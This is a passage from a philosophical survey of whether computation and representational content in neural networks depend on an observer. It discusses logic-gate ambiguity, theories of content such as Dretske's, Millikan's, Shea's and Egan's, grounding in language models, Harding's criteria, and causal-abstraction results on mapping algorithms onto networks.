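| 5 V | 0 V | 0 V | 1, 0 gives 0 | 0, 1 gives 1 |
| 5 V | 5 V | 5 V | 1, 1 gives 1 | 0, 0 gives 0 |

The first reading is AND and the second is OR. Causal constraints cannot decide between them. The table covers every possible input, so there are no further counterfactuals to test. The three wires are distinct parts, so the gate also meets Chalmers's stricter condition on both readings. Anyone using either reading will always predict the output voltage correctly.

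Still, we can measure how much freedom the observer has. If each of the three wires can have its own convention about which voltage means 1, there are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 ways to label the gate, and each gives a different function. There are 16 possible functions of two binary inputs, so the observer can read the gate as computing exactly half of them. No labelling gives "exclusive or", for example, which outputs 1 when exactly one input is 1, and so in two of the four cases. This gate outputs one voltage in three of the cases and the other voltage in the fourth, and relabelling the wires cannot change that.

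Bishop and Nasuto concede in a footnote that fewer readings remain consistent as a logical system becomes more complex, though they maintain that its function always depends partly on the mapping. Some circuits compute the same function even when 0 and 1 are swapped throughout. One is the full adder, the standard circuit for adding three binary digits. If its inputs are at 5, 5 and 0 volts, its "twos" output is at 5 volts and its "ones" output is at 0 volts. If 5 volts means 1, the circuit has added 1, 1 and 0 to get 2. If 0 volts means 1, it has added 0, 0 and 1 to get 1.

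Where the ambiguity remains, it may matter less than it seems to. Suppose the gate controls a safe with two keys. Each input is at 5 volts when its key is turned, and the door opens when the output is at 5 volts. Someone who calls it an AND gate will say that the door opens exactly when both keys are turned. Someone who calls it an OR gate will say that the door stays shut exactly when at least one key is not turned. These statements describe the same behavior, and the two people disagree only about which voltage to call 1.

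The safe settles the matter only because its wires are connected to keys and a door, and the same device could be connected to other things. Bishop and Nasuto describe a chess program that could also control a strip of coloured lights in an art installation, and conclude that there is no fact about what the program is doing apart from the human practices around it. They seem right that it isn't playing chess in the installation. But the program goes through the same steps in both settings, and someone who understood those steps could predict which light would change next. Theories of content address whether a state's connections to the outside world determine what it stands for.

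Trained networks have their own version of the AND/OR ambiguity. If two units have activations A and B, and A minus B is positive for faces while B minus A is positive for houses, no experiment could show that one of these differences is the correct variable. This ambiguity is harmless because the two differ only in sign and lead to the same predictions about the effect of changing (A, B) from (3, 2) to (2, 3).

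### Lerchner's mapmaker

Lerchner (2026), of Google DeepMind, goes further than Searle in *The Abstraction Fallacy*. He starts from the premise that physics is continuous, whereas symbolic computation needs a finite set of meaningful states. He argues that physics does not supply this division, so it must come from a mapmaker, who has to be "an active, experiencing cognitive agent". He concludes that computation is a mapmaker's description of a physical process and not part of the process itself.

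Lerchner concludes from this that running a program could never produce consciousness, because computation requires a conscious mapmaker to exist first. This conclusion depends on the mapmaker being conscious, but the earlier steps of the argument matter more to someone trying to interpret a network. If nothing in a network divides its activity into states, then an algorithm that someone claims to have found there comes only from the mapmaker.

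*Intrinsic Computational Functionalism* (Ma and Kanai, 2026) describes one of his examples, a sequence of voltages that someone could read as Beethoven's Fifth Symphony, as the same music backwards and upside down, or as a series of stock prices. The example shows that a single sequence can have many readings, but it has the same weakness as the rock example, because a recording of one run doesn't show what the system would have done under other conditions.

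According to Ma and Kanai, Lerchner also argues more generally that even calling something a "hidden state" labels it. The term is a label, but a system can have divisions that nobody has labelled. In an ordinary logic circuit, 4.8 volts and 5.1 volts on a wire have the same effect on the next gate, while 0.2 volts has a different effect. Ma and Kanai draw on Gualtiero Piccinini's work on physical computation to argue that the names "0" and "1" are arbitrary, but the way the mechanism processes the voltages determines which of them belong together. Neurons also fire in an all-or-none way without anyone having calibrated them, and McCulloch and Pitts based their logic on this property.

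According to Ma and Kanai, Lerchner distinguishes this physical discreteness from the assignment of meaningful symbols. But if a circuit can divide its own states, a mapmaker is needed only to give them meaning. His argument then seems to be about content, and the part about computation becomes much weaker.

The argument does, however, point to a real risk in the study of networks, which is that researchers may draw boundaries that correspond to nothing in the network. A researcher might count a unit as "active" when its activation exceeds 1, even though activations of 0.9 and 1.1 may have almost the same effect. Other boundaries are part of the network itself. Many units output zero when their total input is negative, so totals of −1 and −5 have exactly the same effect on later layers, while a total of 5 has a different one. Someone who knows the weights and the functions can find this boundary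 without deciding what it means.

### Renaming and intervening

Ma and Kanai reply to Lerchner and the rest of this tradition by distinguishing renaming a system's states, which does not change how the system behaves, from intervening, which means setting a state to a new value and letting the system run from there. They hold that a system's causal organisation, meaning how its states depend on one another under intervention, stays the same however anyone relabels the states, just as a triangle's angles stay the same however we draw the axes.

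Suppose a researcher claims that the later layers of a network respond to units A and B only through A minus B. Then adding 1 to both units should leave the output unchanged, and the claim is wrong if the output changes. Renaming A minus B from "face" to "stock price" doesn't change this prediction. As Ma and Kanai put it, a labelling can't be empirically wrong about a system, but a choice of which interventions or level of detail to use can be.

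Ma and Kanai do not claim to have removed the observer completely, since scientists still decide where the system ends, which variables describe it and which interventions to consider. They say that experiments constrain these decisions and that, once scientists have made them, the system's dynamics can determine the right level of detail. One proposal is to pick the level at which setting the current state gives the most information about the next state. But Ma and Kanai admit that other criteria could select a different level in the same system, and that theorists have to choose between them.

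Bishop and Nasuto, responding to Kanai's own statement of this view, agree that the causal organisation of a physical system is intrinsic to it and does not depend on an observer. They object that "the right organisation" describes a type that many different systems could share. Types are abstract, they argue, so a mapmaker still has to decide which systems belong to the type. (They also argue that consciousness requires metabolism, but that would not affect whether a network computes.)

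This objection would also apply to properties that don't depend on an observer. "Sphere" is also an abstract type that people chose to name, but whether a particular ball is a sphere doesn't depend on people. Bishop and Nasuto themselves rely on an abstract type when they say what is special about living things. They hold that a living system has a closed organisation, in which the whole produces and maintains its own parts, and they describe this as an all-or-nothing algebraic property. If a cell can have that property without a mapmaker, it's hard to see why a network couldn't have a particular pattern of causes and effects without one.

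They make a better point about accounts on which a computational model is good if its parts correspond to real parts of a mechanism. They say this requirement ensures that a map is accurate, but not that it is the only accurate one. For example, one researcher could describe the two units by the values of A and B, and another by the sum and difference of those values. Each can calculate the other's variables exactly, so the researchers agree about the result of every possible intervention. These two choices of variables therefore lead to the same predictions, although Ma and Kanai say that competing choices lead to different ones.

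There may still be a reason to prefer one description. If later layers respond only to the difference, the second researcher can ignore the sum, while the first has to track both units. It is a fact about the network that one variable is enough. Someone who thinks observers choose the vehicles could reply that only an observer cares about having fewer variables. But the observer did not decide that the sum has no effect, and if the sum did affect later layers, the second researcher would need both variables too.

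## Theories of what fixes the content of an internal state

Researchers can agree on which states a system has and how each state affects the others, yet disagree about what one of those states represents. Philosophers usually illustrate this problem with a frog. In 1959 Lettvin, Maturana, McCulloch and Pitts reported that some cells in the frog's retina respond strongly when a small dark object moves across the frog's field of view. Frogs snap at such objects, which in a pond are often flies. But a frog will also snap at a dark pellet that an experimenter flicks past it. The problem is whether the frog has misrepresented the pellet as a fly or correctly represented something small, dark and moving.

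Correlation alone isn't enough to determine whether a cell represents flies or small dark moving things, just as it wasn't enough to decide between a face and a round outline. If flies are the only small dark moving things in a pond, a cell that responds to all of them carries the same amount of information about both.

Suppose a visual cell responds to small dark moving things, and the only such things around are flies. Its activity then correlates equally well with both. If moving pellets are added and the cell responds to them too, it correlates less well with flies but as well as before with small dark moving things. However, if a state represented whatever it correlated with best, the cell would not represent small dark moving things either. It correlates better with a moving patch of shade on the retina, since an object behind a leaf has no effect on it, and better still with the chemical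 signals from neighbouring cells. Every state would then represent its own immediate cause and would hardly ever be wrong.

The philosopher Jerry Fodor raised a related difficulty called the disjunction problem. In Landau and Keren's version, a horse in poor light triggers a state that dogs usually trigger. We want to say that the state means "dog" and is mistaken. But the state correlates better with "dog, or horse in poor light", and if that is what it means, there is no mistake.

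### Information plus a function

Fred Dretske based his theory on a strict notion of information, on which a signal carries the information that there is a fly only if there is one. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) points out that if representing something were just carrying information about it, misrepresentation would be impossible. A frog's response to a pellet could not misrepresent the pellet as a fly, because the response does not carry the information that there is a fly.

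Dretske therefore proposed that a state represents whatever it has the function of indicating, even when it fails to indicate it. The needle of a car's fuel gauge indicates both the fuel level and the current in the gauge's wire, but its function is to indicate the fuel level. If it points to "full" when the tank is empty, the gauge is wrong, even though the needle indicates the current correctly.

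A gauge gets its function from engineers, and Dretske thought that an animal's internal states could get theirs from learning. A state that happens to indicate food comes to control a movement because it indicates food, and indicating food then becomes its function. Wu (2026), in *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis*, objects that a system can acquire such a function only if it already has the right causal organisation, so the learning step presupposes part of what it should explain. This is a problem for explaining how the first representations arose, but it matters less for determining what a particular state represents, especially in an artificial network, where engineers set up the layers and connections before training.

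A bigger gap here is that the frog's cell always indicated both food and small dark moving things, so saying that it has the function of indicating something does not specify which of the two that is.

### Selection history

Ruth Millikan and Karen Neander derive functions from natural selection. A heart pumps blood and also makes a thumping noise, but only the pumping helped animals survive, so pumping is the heart's function. According to Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, Neander emphasises the part of the animal that produces a representation, while Millikan emphasises the part that consumes it.

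In the frog, the consumer is the machinery for striking and swallowing. Striking helped the frog's ancestors only when the object was food, so for Millikan the content is roughly "frog food here", and a response to a pellet is a mistake. The producer is the retina, which cannot detect nutrition. Selection favoured its tendency to respond to small dark moving things, so for Neander the content is "small dark moving thing", and the frog represents the pellet correctly even though it isn't food. On her kind of theory, a mistake requires a malfunction inside the frog, such as a damaged cell responding to a pale, motionless stone.

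On historical theories, the content of an internal state depends on its history, not on what an observer finds interesting. Donald Davidson's Swampman example shows an odd consequence of this view. Lightning strikes a swamp and accidentally produces a molecule-for-molecule duplicate of a person. Swampman behaves exactly as the person would, but he has no ancestors and has never learned anything, so on a strict historical theory none of his states represents anything.

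### What explains success

Nicholas Shea still ties content to history but allows a much shorter history to count. As Landau and Keren report, he accepts that Swampman would start without settled content, but he thinks Swampman's states would acquire it as Swampman dealt with his surroundings and learned from feedback.

Shea's theory starts from what he calls a task function, which is roughly an outcome that a system achieves reliably because selection or learning has stabilised it. A state represents something if it correlates with that thing and the correlation helps to explain how the system achieves the outcome. For the frog, the outcome is getting fed. Striking at small dark moving things kept frogs alive because those things were usually food, and an explanation that left this out would make the frog's success look like luck. Orlandi gives Shea's content for the toad, a close relative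 with the same problem, as a "nutritious flying object", and Neander's as a moving wormlike stimulus. (The source is Orlandi (2026), in *Frances Egan’s Deflating Mental Representation*, a book review.)

| Theory | What decides the content | Content of the frog's state | Response to a pellet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best correlation | The closest statistical match | Its immediate cause | Correct |
| Millikan | What made acting on the state useful to ancestors | Food | Mistake |
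| Neander | What selection favoured responding to | Small dark moving thing | Correct |
| Shea | The correlation that explains success at the task | Flying food | Mistake |

Shea also allows that states can represent something partly by sharing its structure, as a map shares the layout of a city. Language models offer examples of shared structure. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (Coelho Mollo and Millière, 2023) describes an experiment in which GPT-3, an early large language model, was given some colour words paired with codes for their amounts of red, green and blue. It then did well at producing codes for other colour words, which suggests that its states for colour words are arranged much like the colours themselves.

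Coelho Mollo and Millière deny that this arrangement is enough to make the states about colours, because matching structures are trivially easy to find. Three evenly spaced points match three shades of grey, but they also match three houses in a street. Putnam's rock example raises the same problem for computation. The remedy is to require that the states also have a causal or historical relation to one of the things they match. Coelho Mollo and Millière allow a possible exception for words like "and" and "or", whose meaning may consist entirely in their relations to other words.

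### Ramsey's job description

William Ramsey argues that before asking what a state represents, we should ask what job it does that makes it a representation at all. All of these theories can neglect that question. According to Wu, Ramsey thinks most of the supposed representations in cognitive science do no such job.

An electric doorbell shows why one might think that a state can have a function, and sometimes fail at it, without representing anything. The current in the doorbell's wire correlates with someone pressing the button, and an electrician installed the wire for that reason. A short circuit will also ring the bell when nobody is there. Yet we understand the doorbell completely once we know that the button closes a circuit and the current moves a hammer. Saying that the current represents a visitor adds nothing to this explanation. If a frog's retinal cell just triggers a strike,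 it may not represent anything either.

A street map meets this standard better than a relay does, because a walker can use it to plan a route through streets that are out of sight, and we could not explain the walker's success without mentioning that the map matches the streets. By the same standard, a network unit that responds to faces and raises the probability of the output "face" looks like a relay, while a group of states that tracks a whole chessboard and affects the choice among many different moves looks more like a map. Many cases fall in between, and the standard does not specify exactly when a complicated relay becomes a representation.

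Wu also requires that later operations be sensitive to what a state is about, not just to its position in a statistical space. If this means that the content itself must have causal effects, it's hard to see how anything could meet the requirement, because even a neuron responds only to the signals that reach it, whatever they are about. The requirement is reasonable if it means that later operations treat the state in a way that suits what it represents, but then a trained network might meet it too.

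### A code for the experimenter

Romain Brette argued in *Is coding a relevant metaphor for the brain?* (2019) that a "neural code" is often a code only for the experimenter. Suppose a neuron fires 10 times for a sound on the left and 20 times for a sound on the right. An experimenter who plays every sound at the same volume can read the direction from the count. But if louder sounds also make the neuron fire more, a count of 20 might mean a quiet sound on the right or a loud one on the left. The experimenter can tell which because they know the volume, which can't be determined from the count. Brette also argued that such a code carries information only for someone who already knows what the signals refer to, whereas a brain has to work out what is in the world from how its signals relate to its actions.

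David Barack and Andrew Jaegle replied in the same journal that Brette had misdescribed the causal claims involved. Scientists often study a complex system by taking it apart and asking what each component contributes, and they consider talk of coding a legitimate case of this. Their view seems right about the example, because a second neuron might respond only to volume, and a later area that received both signals could distinguish the loud sound on the left from the quiet one on the right. Whether any later area does so depends on the brain, not the experimenter.

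Brette's second point is harder to answer with a theory based only on correlation. But an owl doesn't need a table listing what each count means to turn towards a sound. If turning that way has helped it catch mice, Shea's theory already provides a basis for saying what the signal represents.

### Egan's gloss

Some philosophers take the rival verdicts on the frog as a sign that nothing about the frog decides between them. In *Brains Blog precis of Deflating Mental Representation*, a summary of her 2025 book, Egan denies that any special relation connects a state to what it is about. She thinks that vehicles and the brain's computations on them are real, but that content is a gloss, an informal description that theorists add for their own purposes. A theorist might say that the cell represents a fly when studying the frog's place in its environment, food when studying its survival, and a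 small dark moving thing when studying how the prey-catching mechanism works.

Egan's main examples come from vision. One early stage computes how quickly the intensity of light changes from point to point in an image. In normal surroundings, sharp changes usually occur at the edges of objects. Egan holds that this computation and this fact about the environment explain how an animal finds edges, without mentioning representation. Saying that a state "represents an edge" is a useful gloss because it lets us sort the results into correct ones and mistakes, but on her view they are correct or mistaken only relative to that gloss.

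Egan lets the theorist choose the content of a representation but not its vehicle, the internal state that carries the content. The state must correlate with whatever the theorist picks, so no purpose would justify saying that the frog's cell represents the phase of the moon.

Orlandi finds the argument from rival contents unconvincing. We cannot say exactly what the toad's neurons represent, but Orlandi argues that this does not show that they represent nothing, or that what they represent depends on our interests. Egan also argues that the same kind of state could have a different content, or none, in another system. Orlandi replies that an aneroid barometer, which measures air pressure, can serve as an altimeter in one setting and a tyre gauge in another, and that its readings have a real meaning in each.

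### Does content explain anything?

In *Decoding Cognitive Neuroscience*, Heemskerk (2025) accepts Egan's standards for including content in a scientific theory and argues that content sometimes meets them. Egan requires that the theory use content to tell states apart, and that a natural relation determine the content, rather than convenience for communication. She thinks content fails the first condition because it can change while the system stays exactly the same. For example, the computation that finds edges in vision could in principle be part of hearing.

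Heemskerk replies that we should ask whether a change in content would alter how, or how well, a system performs its task. He argues that it would in Chang and Tsao's 2017 study of face recognition, where he takes the content of the states to depend on what the system can discriminate and decode, not on what readers of the study find intuitive. This bears on a choice that Egan leaves to the theorist, whether to describe a state as representing a face or two dots above a curved line. If a few marks on paper trigger the state as strongly as a real face, and the rest of the system treats the two alike, then "face" is at least a poor description of what the state distinguishes.

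Egan could accept all of this and treat it as part of the computation and its usual surroundings. The two sides would then agree about which facts explain the behaviour, and much of their remaining disagreement would be about whether to call some of those facts "content".

In *Vehicle realism, content pragmatism*, Mace and Roskies attack the other half of Egan's view, her realism about vehicles. Neuroscientists identify vehicles by looking for a signal that correlates with something they have chosen, such as a feature of the stimulus, and they revise their idea of both the signal and what it correlates with as they go. A researcher might begin with the firing rate of one cell and end up with the timing of spikes across a population. Mace and Roskies argue that if content guides the search at every step, it cannot be a mere gloss on vehicles that are real independently of it. They suspect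 that Egan will have to become either a realist or a pragmatist about both vehicles and content.

However, how something is discovered doesn't usually determine whether it is real. Astronomers found Neptune by looking for something that would explain irregularities in the orbit of Uranus, but Neptune would exist even if they had never studied Uranus. Mace and Roskies anticipate this kind of objection and allow that a complete theory might describe the brain in purely causal terms, but they think it is artificial to separate such a theory from the work that produced it.

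Their objection is stronger for brains than for artificial networks. In an artificial network, a researcher may find the direction A minus B by looking for faces, but can then test whether later layers respond to this difference and ignore the sum by changing the two units, without referring to faces. Researchers cannot yet set thousands of neurons in a brain to chosen values one by one, so it is much harder to confirm a vehicle there without relying on the content used to find it.

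Another objection uses the gate that computes AND on one reading and OR on the other. In *On Egan's Conception of Computation*, Shagrir connects such a gate to pressure sensors on the left and right sides of a robot's hand. In one arrangement, high voltages stand for pressure and the output is high when there is pressure on either side, so we would explain the arm's movement by saying that the gate computes OR. In the other, low voltages stand for pressure and the same gate's output is low only when there is pressure on both sides, so we would say it computes AND. Shagrir suggests that what the voltages represent determines which function the gate computes. If so, Egan cannot treat the content as a gloss while treating the computation as real.

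She could fall back on the pattern of voltages, which is the same on both readings, and treat "AND" and "OR" as glosses too. Shagrir points out that this would be a problem for her, because the mathematical function is supposed to be part of the real theory. It would be less of a problem for someone studying networks, because both readings give the same predictions, as they did for the safe with two keys.

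### Whether training counts as selection

A trained network has a history that engineers can record in full. If the network does better when later layers respond to A minus B, training strengthens that response. Training adjusts one network rather than selecting among rivals, so it resembles learning more than natural selection. This kind of history is enough to fix content on Shea's theory, but not on a theory that requires an evolutionary past.

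Harding mentions several complications. Engineers usually train a language model in stages that reward different things, so a state may acquire one function early and another later. Language models can also pick up a task from examples in the text they are given, without any change to their weights, and it is unclear whether this counts as the right kind of learning. People also stop using models that perform badly, which is something like natural selection.

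Networks also make Swampman less far-fetched. Suppose a random number generator happened to produce a file identical to the weights of a trained model. The two networks would respond in the same way to every input and to every change a researcher made to their activations. On a strictly historical theory, only the trained network would have states with content, so no experiment on activations could detect content as such a theory defines it. Content would still not depend on an observer, because whether training happened is a historical fact, but researchers would have to study the training as well as the network.

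Even if training does count as a source of function, we still need to know which function it gave the network. A language model first learns to predict the next token, which is a word or part of a word. A good predictor will continue a flat-Earth believer's post by writing that the Earth is flat. *Misrepresentation as a Barrier for Interp (Part I)* objects that a model that predicts text well does not seem to be misrepresenting anything by its own standards, though an outside interpreter may well say that it is wrong about the world.

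### Borrowed meaning

Stevan Harnad posed an early version of this problem in 1990. He imagined someone who knows no Chinese trying to learn it from a dictionary written only in Chinese. Looking up one string of symbols leads only to other strings, never to anything the symbols refer to. Harnad concluded that the symbols in classical AI programs had meaning only for the people who read them. Language models work on lists of numbers, or vectors, instead of symbols, and Coelho Mollo and Millière call the corresponding problem for these models the vector grounding problem.

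*The Vector Grounding Problem* distinguishes five things that people mean by "grounding", such as links between words and sensory experience or between words and other words. Only one of the five, referential grounding, connects a representation to the thing in the world that it is about, and the paper takes the problem to concern this kind. The published version (2026) argues that a state needs a causal or informational relation to something in the world and a history of selection that gave it the function of carrying this information. Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground ‘Grounding’*, agrees that referential grounding is the relevant kind but holds that the problem remains unsolved.

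The first condition may not rule out a model trained only on text, though it seems to. Most people have never been near enriched uranium. They have only heard or read about it from others, many of whom had also only heard or read about it, yet their thoughts are still about uranium. Coelho Mollo and Millière see a language model as one more link in such a chain. Its states would depend on people for how they came to have meaning, but they could have that meaning without anyone interpreting them. A child who learns the word "quark" from a teacher also depends on someone else for its meaning, and nobody concludes that the child's thoughts are about quarks only when the teacher interprets them that way.

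For the second condition, they rely mostly on reinforcement learning from human feedback, a later stage of training. People rank a model's answers by criteria such as honesty, a second model learns to predict the rankings, and training then adjusts the first model to score well. They argue that this stage gives the model the function of producing true statements, because the honesty of an answer depends on the facts. A false statement is then a failure to perform that function, even if it is a likely continuation of the text.

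This argument seems to overlook that the rankings reward what people believe to be true. Suppose that raters are right about 95 questions in 100. On the other 5, training favours the false answer that they accept. A state that tracks what raters will accept therefore helps on all 100 questions, while a state that tracks the truth helps on only 95. The frog case doesn't have this problem, because a pellet that fools the frog still doesn't feed it. If the engineers' intention to reward truth settles the function, as it does for a fuel gauge, then the content depends partly on people after all. The argument works better where training checks answers against something other than opinion, for instance by testing whether a program written by the model works.

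Coelho Mollo and Millière also suggest, more tentatively, that predicting text may sometimes be enough to give a model's internal states content about the world. A model trained only to predict legal moves in a board game may come to track the position of the pieces because doing so improves its predictions. Cameras and robot bodies are neither necessary nor sufficient. A model that receives images may represent only patterns of pixels unless its training made something beyond the pixels matter. They think newer robot models are more promising, because training selects some of the models' states for helping the robots act successfully.

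Wojciech Kryszak, a reader of their post, objected that people also tune the internal states of an ordinary industrial controller to guide successful behaviour. Ramsey's doorbell raises the same problem. Selection for carrying information may be enough to determine what a state would represent, but not to show that it represents anything.

Language models might have content that fits no human concept. Training might lead a model to track some feature of the world that matters for prediction but that people have never named. A theory on which content comes from training allows for this. Such a state would look meaningless, or seem to match several words badly, to a researcher who can only test states against a list of human words.

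### Harding's three criteria

Harding sets the grounding problem aside and asks what evidence would justify saying that a set of activations represents a property of a model's input. Drawing on Shea and others, she offers three criteria as building blocks rather than a complete theory. The activations must carry information about the property, the model must use this information to perform its task, and the activations must be able, at least in principle, to misrepresent the property. In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) adopt the same criteria for research on the inner workings of networks.

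Researchers can estimate a lower bound on the information that activations carry about a property of the input, such as whether a sentence's subject is singular. They train a probe to predict the property from the activations, then test it on new inputs. Apart from sampling error, the probe's average error in bits is at least as large as the uncertainty that remains when the activations are known. If half of the test sentences have singular subjects, the uncertainty without the activations is 1 bit, so an average error of 0.2 bits means the activations carry at least 0.8 bits about the property.

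To test whether the model uses the information, the researcher next removes it from the activations, changing as little else as possible, and checks whether the output gets worse in the expected way. Suppose a model is given "the man with the children" and assigns "is" a probability of 99% and "are" 1%. If removing the information about whether the subject is singular or plural changes both to 50%, the model was probably using it. If the probabilities instead become 99% for "was" and 1% for "were", performance may have suffered, but the model still favors a singular verb, so the experiment has damaged something else.

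**Misrepresentation.** Harding imagines that the language model BERT wrongly judges "John danced waltzes across the room" to be ungrammatical, and that someone attributes the error to BERT treating "waltzes" as a verb. To test this explanation, a researcher changes the activations so that probes classify "waltzes" as a noun, while leaving the rest unchanged. If BERT becomes more likely to accept the sentence, this supports the claim that it had misrepresented the word. On this account, misrepresentation requires a state that leads later layers to treat the input as something it is not, and not just an output that a researcher considers wrong.

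The hardest part is leaving everything else unchanged. As with the colour and ripeness of apples, researchers can separate only the properties they think to test. For example, a state that seems to represent whether the subject is singular or plural might instead represent whether the first noun is. Researchers can separate the two with a sentence like "Behind the children, the man waves", in which the first noun is plural and the subject is singular. Where two properties are too closely correlated for any such test, Harding allows that it may be indeterminate which one the activations represent.

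Some philosophers think the third criterion is unnecessary. *Representation in large language models*, which compares its own account with Harding's, drops it on the grounds that neither representation nor misrepresentation explains anything alone. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024), which sets out when a model's states count as beliefs, calls the criterion redundant for that purpose and requires coherence among the beliefs instead. But the frog example suggests a reason to keep it. Without some account of error, a researcher can protect any claim about content by widening the content to cover the exceptions.

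The first of these papers, *Representation in large language models* (2025), also objects that Harding's criteria apply only relative to a task, so claims about representation become less general. Harding stipulates the task, so what counts as an error also depends on the observer's choice. If the task is to predict the next word of the flat-Earth post, "flat" is a success and there is nothing to correct. The same activations lead to a failure if the task is to state facts about the planet, and they may then count as misrepresenting its shape.

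## Formal results on mapping algorithms onto networks

Harding's test for use requires a researcher to change one piece of information inside a model and leave the rest alone, so the researcher must already know which part of the activations holds it. Researchers usually guess an algorithm that the network might be following, then look for something inside the network that corresponds to each step of the algorithm. Causal abstraction is the mathematical theory of such correspondences. A simple model is a causal abstraction of a detailed one if it correctly predicts the effects of changing the corresponding parts of the detailed model.

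### A circuit and a network that implements it

Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, explain the theory with a task from psychology. Someone sees two pairs of objects and judges whether both pairs have the same relation, which is either "same" or "different". Two diamonds match two smiling faces, because the objects in each pair are the same. A diamond and a square match a smile and a frown, because the objects in each pair are different. Two diamonds do not match a smile and a frown. Humans and chimpanzees can learn the task, but pigeons have not shown that they can. Some psychologists have argued that the task requires a mind that manipulates symbols.

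A simple circuit solves it. The circuit has four inputs, A1 to A4, each 0 or 1. B1 is 1 if A1 equals A2, B2 is 1 if A3 equals A4, and the answer C is 1 if B1 equals B2.

Geiger and colleagues also give a small neural network for the task, with four inputs, two layers of four units and an output. Each unit replaces a negative total with zero. The units in the first layer compute X1 − X2, X2 − X1, X3 − X4 and X4 − X3. At most one of the first two units is above zero, so their sum is d1, the absolute difference between X1 and X2. In the same way, the other two sum to d2, the absolute difference between X3 and X4. The units in the second layer compute d1 − d2, d2 − d1, d1 and d2. The output adds the first two and subtracts 0.99 times each of the others.

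| Inputs | First layer | Second layer | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 0, 0 (both pairs same) | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 |
| 1, 0, 0, 0 (one pair differs) | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 1, 0 | 1 − 0.99 = 0.01 |
| 1, 0, 0, 1 (both pairs differ) | 1, 0, 0, 1 | 0, 0, 1, 1 | −1.98, replaced by 0 |

An output of 0 therefore means "match", and anything higher means "no match". To map the network to the circuit, we can define B1 as 1 when the first two units of the first layer are equal, and B2 as 1 when the other two are equal. The second layer corresponds to nothing in the circuit.

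We can test this map by changing the network. Suppose that it is processing 1, 1, 0, 0, and a researcher gives the first two units of the first layer the values they would have had for 1, 0, 0, 0, which are 1 and 0. The later units then carry on as usual and the output is 0.01, or "no match". The corresponding change to the circuit is to set B1 to 0 while B2 stays at 1, and this also changes the answer to "no match". Researchers call such a swap an interchange intervention. The circuit is a causal abstraction of the network because the two agree after every swap of this kind. In symbols, the requirement is

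τ(Run(Lᵢ)) = Run(H_ω(i))

where L is the network, H is the algorithm, i is a change to the network, ω(i) is the corresponding change to the algorithm, and τ translates the network's states into the algorithm's. Changing the network, running it and translating the result must give the same answer as changing the algorithm and running that.

### One system divided in two ways

That map only grouped units together. Geiger and colleagues use a different circuit to show what can happen when a map is also allowed to mix a system's parts. This circuit gives the same answers as the original circuit, but its parts are D1 and D2. D1 is 1 if the first pair is "same", and D2 computes the answer to the whole task from all four inputs. The output copies D2, and nothing depends on D1. If both pairs are "same", D1 and D2 are both 1, and setting D1 to 0 doesn't change the answer, whereas setting B1 to 0 in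 the original circuit would have changed it.

Suppose someone describes this circuit in new variables, where B1 is D1 and B2 is 1 whenever D1 equals D2. B2 then always shows whether the second pair is "same", because this can be worked out from whether the first pair is "same" and whether the pairs match. The translation loses no information, since comparing B1 with B2 recovers D2. In the new variables, this circuit is exactly the original one.

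To set B1 to 1, a researcher has to fix D1 at 1 and also rewire D2 so that it compares only A3 with A4. Redescribing units A and B by their sum and difference required no rewiring, because a researcher could set the difference just by choosing values for the two units.

If this circuit's parts are D1 and D2, it seems doubtful that the circuit represents whether the second pair is "same". Together they carry the information, but nothing in the circuit uses it. If its parts are B1 and B2, then B2 meets all three of Harding's criteria, because it carries the information, the answer depends on it, and it could be wrong. Geiger and colleagues accept that the circuit represents this relation in a sense, but the vehicle is then an operation on the circuit rather than one of its states. They add that we might not want to explain an animal's success this way. Their reluctance seems justified, because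 the part that compares only A3 with A4 did not exist until the researcher rewired D2.

They therefore define implementation relative to a set of allowed ways to redescribe a system's parts. A system implements an algorithm if the algorithm is a causal abstraction of the system under at least one of these redescriptions. Trained networks usually need some redescription. In 2024, Geiger and other colleagues studied a network that had learned the matching task, and could not find B1 and B2 in any groups of units. They found them after rotating the space of activations, which means replacing the units with new directions such as A minus B and A plus B.

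### Unrestricted maps

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, asked what happens if an alignment map can be any function at all, provided that it is reversible and works on one layer at a time. They proved that any network then maps to any algorithm for the task it solves, under five assumptions:

- The possible inputs can be put in a list, even an endless one. This is true of texts and digital images.
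- Different inputs always produce different activations in every layer. Sutter and colleagues prove that transformers, the type of network behind most language models, almost certainly have this property before training, if their numbers have unlimited precision.
- In every layer, each possible answer has some setting of the activations that produces it.
- The network has room for the algorithm, with a unit for every variable in a suitable order and at least one unit to spare in each layer.
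- The network gives the right answer to every input.

The small network above violates the second assumption, because the inputs 1, 1, 0, 0 and 0, 0, 0, 0 both leave every unit at zero. Large networks are much more likely to satisfy it, at least approximately.

The proof replaces each layer's activations with new coordinates, each of which is a single number that identifies the entire input. Such coordinates exist because there are more real numbers than inputs. Suppose the coordinates for B1 and B2 both hold the code for input 9. That code determines what the values of B1 and B2 should be. If a researcher replaces the B1 coordinate with the one from input 16, the result is a combination that no input would produce. The map has to turn this combination back into activations, so it is defined to assign the combination to unused activations that make the network give the same answer as the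 algorithm. There are always enough unused activations, because any activations that produce an answer have infinitely many close neighbours that also produce it.

The network contributes little here beyond keeping its inputs distinct and being able to produce every answer. The map performs the algorithm's computation, as it did for Chalmers's machine that always outputs zero.

Geiger and colleagues describe the theorem as an even stronger triviality argument than those of Putnam and Searle. Putnam matched a rock to only one run of an automaton, but these maps hold for every input and after swaps, including swaps of one variable that leave the others alone. The theorem is weaker in another way, because it applies only to a network that already gives the right answers, a condition Putnam did not place on the rock. It therefore does not show that a chess program is sorting lists. It is closer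 to Putnam's claim that a system implements every automaton whose input-output behaviour it shares. The maps also fail Chalmers's stricter test, since their coordinates can be spread over a whole layer instead of occupying distinct regions. The theorem supports his warning against letting any grouping of whole states count as a part.

### Maps that researchers could and could not learn

The theorem guarantees that a map exists but not that anyone could find it, so Sutter and colleagues tried to train maps from examples. They tested each map on swaps they had not used to train it, and scored it by how often the network gave the answer the algorithm predicted.

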